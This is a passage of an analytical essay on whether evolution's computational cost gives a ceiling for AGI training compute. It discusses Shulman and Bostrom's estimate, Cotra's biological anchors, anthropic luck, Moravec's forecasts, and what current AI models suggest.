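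Insects account for most of the neurons. About 10^19 of them are alive at any time, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they raised to 10^25 to include all other animals. Humans add little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

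They then supposed that the computer must get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

The amount of computation per neuron is the most uncertain part of the estimate. For each listed value, the table gives the computing speed and the total computation for a one-year run, which is the speed multiplied by 3.2 × 10^7 seconds.

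| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, in outline | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Single neurons, very simply | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Single neurons, with realistic electrical currents | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many separate parts of each neuron | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

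Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. A figure of 10^31 would mean one operation per neuron every 17 minutes, which is far below any rate they list, so it is probably a mistake.

The correction slightly strengthens their conclusion that even another century of growth in computing speed would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would have been almost exactly enough to reach the printed lower end, but reaching the corrected one would take about 120 years.

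### The evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate is part of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is not quite the same as AGI, but most people who use her figures assume the two require similar amounts of computation.

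One of her answers is the evolution anchor, which assumes that developers would need about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

This estimate is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, partly by luck, because two differences roughly cancel. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 30 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, but she assumed about 30 times more computation per neuron. With 10^25 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each, she would have got about 10^44.

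The evolution anchor was the highest of six that Cotra considered. Three of the others assume a neural network roughly the size of a human brain. They differ in the "horizon", roughly how long the network has to act before it gets useful feedback.

| Anchor | Typical estimate | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain computes by the age of 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
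| Neural network, horizon of about half a minute | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

These figures are all for the methods of 2020, and Cotra expected better methods to lower them. She thought it about 90 per cent likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. This is why people often use the anchor as an upper bound, but it is not a firm one, since Cotra said that a 25 per cent chance of needing more would also be defensible.

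### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence, because intelligence is only one of many traits that help an animal reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring.

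An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set problems that gradually get harder. Tests could also be much shorter than lives. If a fly lives for a month, testing a simulated fly for one minute would cut the computation by a factor of about 40,000. Cotra adds that reproduction in nature often depends on luck, and that populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

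Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. They thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might require saving as many as 30.

Developers have saved the most computation so far by replacing evolutionary search with gradient descent, which works out how to adjust all of a neural network's connections at once. To get the same information by trial and error, they would have to change each connection separately and run the network again, which means 100 billion runs for a network with 100 billion connections. Gradient descent uses only about as much computation as a few runs. This comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because evolution can make progress without knowing the effect of every possible change. Even so, Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, thought evolutionary search so inefficient that he cut the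 weight on the evolution anchor to 3 per cent.

### The cost of an environment

Besides neurons, a simulation of evolution would have to compute the weather, food and predators that the real world already supplied. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that leaving out this environment could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude.

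Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify this using two of Sempere's examples. A billion years of running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft would add about 10^28 FLOP, and running the hardware used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would add about 10^30, both of which are negligible compared with 10^41.

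But one copy of Minecraft could not provide an environment for 10^21 animals. If every nematode needed that much computation for its own surroundings, simulating the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48. Animals share their surroundings, so the computation needed for a world with that much detail should fall between these extremes, but nobody knows how much detail is necessary.

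A blogger called Meandering Moose went much further and estimated the computation needed to simulate individual atoms. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, times a million to cover everything else, times 10^16 seconds, gives 10^60 FLOP at one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating molecules takes far more computation than that. Shulman and Bostrom accept that complete physical accuracy would take an infeasible amount of computation, but doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. An artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning might work better and need much less computation, though the failures of artificial life suggest that nobody has found one yet.

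The forecaster Ege Erdil avoided the question of detail by asking how much computation the Earth's energy could have powered. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. Landauer's limit is the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and from this Erdil calculated a theoretical maximum of about 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are much less efficient than the limit, the Earth is warmer than his first calculation assumed, and most sunlight never powers anything alive. This gives about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

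Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a real human brain or body. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The answer depends heavily on how much of the sunlight counts. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight could power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so a total of 6 × 10^40 counts only about one three-millionth of that sunlight. The method also can't limit the computation needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself.

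### Repeating the Earth's luck

Every figure so far assumes that simulating evolution on one Earth would be enough to produce human-level intelligence. Erdil questioned this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* because Earth may have been unusually lucky.

If only one planet in a million gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, someone simulating such planets one after another would need a million of them on average to get one success. That raises the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. A 99 per cent chance of at least one success would require about 4.6 million planets. Under Hard Intelligence, with odds of 1 in 10^1000, the total would be 10^1041 FLOP, which no improvement in computers could make feasible.

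She might do much better by running one simulation for longer. A real planet's habitable window eventually closes, but a simulated planet can stay habitable for as long as the computer runs. Suppose the one-in-a-million odds come from four equally hard steps, each with an expected wait of about 14 windows. A single simulation would then complete all four after about 57 windows on average, which adds fewer than two orders of magnitude to the computation instead of six. With only one hard step, running longer would save nothing, because the expected wait would be a million windows.

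Erdil combined a similar idea, from the AI researcher John Schulman, with Hanson's estimate of how rare expanding civilisations are. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he concluded that luck should add at most about six orders of magnitude to the computation needed. That depends on Hanson's model being roughly right, and on a longer run being able to make up for missing luck. If evolution usually gets stuck with a kind of nervous system that can't lead to human-level intelligence, a longer run won't help, and the researcher will have to start again.

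The anchor needs no correction for hard steps that engineers can skip, such as the origin of complex cells.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected this whole way of forecasting in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He compared it to predicting AGI from the brain's power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AGI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He argued that a machine that works differently uses its resources differently, so we can't infer how much it will need from how much biology needed.

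He expected new methods to matter more than additional computation. No realistic amount of computing power would have let ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple rules, do what the language model GPT-3 did in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* illustrates the point with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel by extrapolating the size of ships until one is as large as the Moon. Even with perfect data, the scientist's forecast would miss the invention of the rocket.

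Cotra's defence is that she was making a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky attacked. She said that researchers could probably build transformative AI with the methods of 2020 if they had an amount of computation somewhere between what a human lifetime uses and what evolution used, not that AI would arrive by a process like evolution. A better method would reduce the computation needed, but the upper bound would still be true.

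This is a fair reply to the comparison with 20 watts, but an amount of computation is an upper bound only if engineers have a method that can use it. Nobody could have built AGI in 1970 with 10^41 FLOP and the programs of the time. Yudkowsky also saw no reason to assume that human ignorance could only make AI need less computation than biology, rather than more.

Shulman and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a different answer, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. They argued that better methods mostly follow better hardware. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, so once they have a certain amount of computation, they soon find good ways to use it. If so, new methods do not arrive at random, and the growth of computing power is still a reasonable guide to progress. The history of neural networks somewhat supports this, since the basic ideas were decades old before computers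 became fast enough to show how well they worked. But the argument supports using computation to forecast progress in general, and gives no particular reason to choose evolution's total as the target.

A commenter on Erdil's post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* made a blunter version of Yudkowsky's complaint, dismissing the anchor because it "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning", the method behind modern AI. This is a strong objection to treating 10^41 FLOP as a prediction, but the figure could still be a correct upper bound, even if it is far too high to be useful.

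### Ten seconds of evolution

Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models, but in December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this includes the later stages of training, in which models learn by trial and error. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that a larger model planned for January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

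At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, 10^26 FLOP is ten seconds of evolution. It is also about a hundred times what she thinks one human brain computes by age 32. Cotra had made a similar comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft at a high level. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than a second of evolution. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should therefore have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish.

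The gap of about fifteen orders of magnitude shows that developers can produce systems that write software and prove theorems with far less computation than evolution used. Errors in the estimate could not account for a gap this large. Even if Cotra's figure for evolution were a million times too high, the gap would still be nine orders of magnitude.

Part of the gap exists because the two totals count different things. Evolution's total includes every animal that ever lived, and nearly all of them were failures or dead ends as steps toward humans. The figure for Claude covers only the training of a model that worked, not the experiments that came before it. Even if those experiments took a thousand times as much computation as training the model, the gap would still be twelve orders of magnitude.

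The models also had a head start, because they learned from text that people had written. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so at 10^24 FLOP each, all human thought comes to at most about 10^35 FLOP. Even if all of it counted as part of a model's training, evolution would still have used a million times as much computation. However, those people had brains that evolution had already produced, and nobody knows how to work out what share of evolution's 10^41 FLOP should count toward a model trained on their writing. So the gap doesn't measure how much better engineers are than natural selection, and it isn't evidence that human-level intelligence evolves easily.

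Better methods account for some of the rest. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than just more computation. Cotra's figures are hard to compare with current models because they assume 2020 methods. If algorithms had become 10,000 times more efficient since then, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to one trained with 10^30 FLOP using the older methods, which is close to her estimate for a short-horizon network.

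The gap also doesn't measure how much more computation developers need to build AGI. They would have to increase training compute a million billion times to reach evolution's 10^41 FLOP, but nothing suggests that AGI requires this much. It might take 10^27 FLOP or 10^35, and evolution's total gives no reason to prefer either figure.

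## What follows for whether and when AGI arrives?

Human evolution is very strong evidence that AGI is possible and moderate evidence that it is not extremely hard to build, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence about difficulty and timing, although we can learn much less from them about how easily intelligence evolves.

### Four different conclusions

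People who appeal to evolution may be arguing that AGI is possible, that the computation it needs has an upper limit, that it is not extremely hard to build, or that it is near. Each conclusion needs different support.

| Conclusion | What must be true of evolution | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | It produced human intelligence by physical processes, with any amount of luck | A reason to think that computers can do what brains do |
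| There is a useful ceiling on the computation needed | It did not need extraordinary luck | An estimate of evolution's computation, and a method that could use as much |
| AGI is not extremely hard | It did not need extraordinary luck | Evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem |
| AGI is near | It did not need extraordinary luck | All of the above evidence about engineers, plus a rate of progress and the distance left to go |

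AGI could be possible even if Hard Intelligence were true, because a brain that evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 is still a physical system with human-level intelligence.

A useful ceiling needs more than this, because any luck in evolution multiplies the computation needed to repeat it. Even a low ceiling would not be a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since engineers may find a method that needs much less computation. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's at the funder Open Philanthropy, writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of her report but still finds it useful.

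AGI could be possible and still be extremely hard to build. Moravec (1976) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He also argued that we should not expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for our technology to build. This reasoning is reasonable for sonar or wings, but the observation selection effect makes it unsafe for intelligence.

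A problem that is not extremely hard could still take twenty or five hundred years to solve. Shulman asks in his slides how likely AI is by 2040, by 2100 and by 3000. The history of life gives no reason to favour one of these dates over another.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the evidence fits together. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence and ignores intermediate possibilities. She reasons by SSA, under which her own existence doesn't change the odds, and decides that the other evidence favours Non-hard Intelligence by 5 to 1. Her probability for Non-hard Intelligence rises from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

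A ratio of 5 to 1 is a demanding assumption. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the probability that intelligence is hard is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. The abilities of crows and octopuses count against a hard step between simple nervous systems and complex brains, but not against luck in the evolution of the first neurons or in the last step to humans. If the forecaster had divided her probability for Hard Intelligence equally among these three possibilities, ruling out one would favour Non-hard Intelligence by only 1.5 to 1. To reach 5 to 1, she has to eliminate four-fifths of her probability for Hard Intelligence, for example by also relying on how quickly humans evolved from apes. Shulman describes the likelihood ratios from this kind of reasoning as "not extreme", so the answer depends heavily on the starting odds.

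Now suppose that she gives a 30 per cent probability to SIA, under which Non-hard Intelligence is almost certain. The average is:

0.7 × 83% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 88%

If she had started at 10 to 1 against Non-hard Intelligence, the same steps would give her about 53 per cent.

Averaging in this way is contested because it treats SSA and SIA like competing forecasts, although they are rules for reasoning and no observation will settle which is correct. The result also depends on the order of the steps. The forecaster worked out a probability under each theory and then averaged the two. If she had averaged the likelihood ratios first, even a 1 per cent probability of SIA would have made her practically certain of Non-hard Intelligence, because SIA favours it by a factor of about 10^1000. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing between these procedures, and someone who accepts Armstrong's decision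 theory would reject both.

The forecaster also has to estimate how likely engineers are to succeed where evolution did. Suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of eventually building AGI if Non-hard Intelligence is true. They might succeed even under Hard Intelligence, because they can skip some of evolution's steps and learn from human brains and human writing, so she gives that a 40 per cent chance. The total is:

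0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 40% ≈ 75%

Without the evidence about evolution, her even odds would have given an estimate of 60 per cent. The evidence from fossils, animals and anthropics has therefore raised her estimate by 15 percentage points. If she thought engineers equally likely to succeed either way, this evidence would not have changed her estimate.

### From difficulty to a date

The result of 75 per cent has no date attached. To get one, the forecaster needs to know how much computation AGI requires, how much developers already have, and how fast that is growing:

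years left = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Evolution can help us estimate at most how much computation AGI needs, and the arrival date also depends on how fast computation grows. The largest AI models of 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is 10^18 times as much. Reaching it from the 2020 level would take about 32 years if effective computation (which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware) grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or about 17 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

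Those two rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about why Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected growth of about 3.6 times a year, but the real figure was about 10.7. Their largest mistake was about algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the expected 30. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. When John Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030 without any new evidence about evolution.

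### Moravec's dates

Moravec made forecasts with dates for more than two decades, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) explains how they changed. The table adds a forecast from *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec 1978) and one from a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University includes in a collection of predictions.

| When he made the forecast | What he expected | By when |
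|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A trillion operations per second, given an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 |
| Late 1970s | Enough power in a supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1995 | No job that people do better than robots | 2040 |
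| Late 1990s | 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | About 2030 |

Only the 2010 date came from evolution's timetable. Moravec estimated that evolution took 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected the next stage in 2010.

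The comparison fails for two reasons. First, current dates put early nervous systems about 600 million years ago and wormlike animals not long afterwards, so the three periods were not equal. Second, Moravec got his 30-year interval from the history of electronics, so even equal periods would not have supported it. The evolutionary dates only made it seem natural that one more interval would be enough.

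His forecasts about hardware were much better. In 1978 he expected that by the twenty-first century a ten-million-dollar computer would be powerful enough for human-level intelligence. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and got more than 10 trillion operations per second, which matched his 1980s estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2025 a graphics card that could do about 100 trillion operations per second went on sale for about 2,000 dollars.

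But human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. That supports McCarthy, who used to joke that the field still needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec has a partial defence, because he said as early as 1974 that a powerful computer would be a platform for developing the algorithms, not a finished mind. Neural networks improved greatly once researchers had enough computing power, roughly as he had predicted.

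Moravec was less successful at predicting what the machines would be like. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) drew a loose parallel with animal evolution and thought that computers could make robots with reptile-like senses and movement possible within a decade. His comparison in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* has lasted better. There, Moravec (1998) described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks, which he expected to be under water within half a century. Computers have matched people at theorem proving before movement, as he expected, though conversation was easier for them than he thought.

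虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview with Moravec, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted. He admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not foreseen how quickly neural networks would learn their abilities from data.

### The 2012 verdict

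Shulman and Bostrom were more cautious than Moravec and gave no date. They concluded that the evolutionary argument survives observation selection effects, with strong support from SIA and "perhaps moderate support" from SSA.

This split verdict still stands, because the dispute between SSA and SIA is no closer to being resolved. But Shulman and Bostrom also left open whether optimism about engineers was justified, and suggested that computer scientists could investigate how easily ordinary programming techniques reproduce what evolution designed. The rapid progress of neural networks since 2012 has answered much of this question.

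### What current AI suggests about evolution

We can also reverse the argument and ask what engineers' success implies about evolution. Current AI has an advantage over human intelligence as evidence, because no selection effect guaranteed that we would see it succeed. People would exist, and could ask how hard intelligence is to produce, even if every AI project had failed. AI's success can therefore change our estimate of that difficulty.

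Recent progress in AI bears most directly on one part of Hard Intelligence, the claim that workable algorithms are rare and that no smooth path leads to them. If that were true, engineers who trained simple networks by making many small adjustments should not have got very far. Instead, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors* notes, performance has mostly risen predictably as developers used more computation. Many experts had not expected this. *What is the future of intelligence* summarises an essay by a researcher trained in computational neuroscience who once shared the mainstream view that next-word predictors would never reason, understand jokes or debug code without new scientific insights, probably from the study of the brain. Larger versions of these predictors then began to do these things.

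Current AI is no evidence about whether intelligent life is rare for other reasons, such as complex cells being unlikely to evolve.

The evidence also depends on human minds, because language models learn from what people wrote. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think it is misleading to say these models learn at all. They describe training as greatly accelerated evolution "in environments of pure text", and the models' command of language as convergent evolution. If they are right, language models are another lineage that evolved intelligence, like crows and octopuses.

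But crows evolved by natural selection, which works without examples of human thought. A language model is trained to predict human sentences, so it is not surprising that it ends up with some human abilities.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing AI training with evolution. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation, whereas AI training keeps what the system learns. On Pope's account, training is closer to a single, extremely long life than to the history of a species. If so, the success of language models would show that simple learning methods can achieve a lot with enough data, but it would be weaker evidence about how easily evolution produces a brain that can learn.

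An AI that reached human-level abilities without any human data would be much better evidence. AlphaZero did this for chess and Go, but no system has yet done it for general intelligence.

### How much does evolution still matter?

Language models learned from people, but that hardly matters for forecasting AGI, because engineers will still have human writing to train on. These models can therefore be strong evidence that engineers can build intelligence while being weak evidence that it evolves easily.

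In the invented example, the evolutionary evidence raised the chance of eventual success from 60 to 75 per cent. How much that increase still matters depends on how strongly today's AI supports the same conclusion. Suppose that AI as capable as today's is 20 times as likely if engineers will eventually build AGI as it is if they never will. Someone who starts at 60 per cent should then move to 97 per cent, and someone who starts at 75 per cent should move to 98, so the evolutionary evidence makes almost no difference. If it is only twice as likely, they should move to 75 and 86 per cent, and the evolutionary evidence still makes a large difference.

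The case for a high ratio is that current systems already do much of what AGI would do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports that by early 2026 they had mastered most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. By the end of the year they often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. For timing, direct evidence now clearly matters more than evolution. The same post notes that Cotra's model gives almost the same dates if we remove all the other anchors, including evolution, and keep only the one for a human brain that works on tasks lasting hours to days.

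The case for a lower ratio is that current systems may lack something essential. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that the greatest human achievements need language, invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. It credits many animals with all of these except complex language, and attributes the limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

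If that list is roughly right, animals and language models are evidence about different parts of the problem. Several lineages evolved brains that control a body and learn from few examples, which are the abilities that have been hardest to build into AI. Only humans evolved complex language, so convergent evolution cannot show how hard it was to evolve, but language models have learned it from text. Animals and language models together are stronger evidence that AGI is not extremely hard to build than either is alone, although these separate successes do not show that the abilities will be easy to combine.

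The evolutionary argument would matter most if current methods stopped improving well short of AGI. Forecasts based on recent trends would then be worth little, and the fact that blind search once produced general intelligence would be more useful. Whether that fact was a reason to expect another method to succeed soon would depend, as it did in 1976, on how lucky evolution had been and how good engineers were at finding new ideas.
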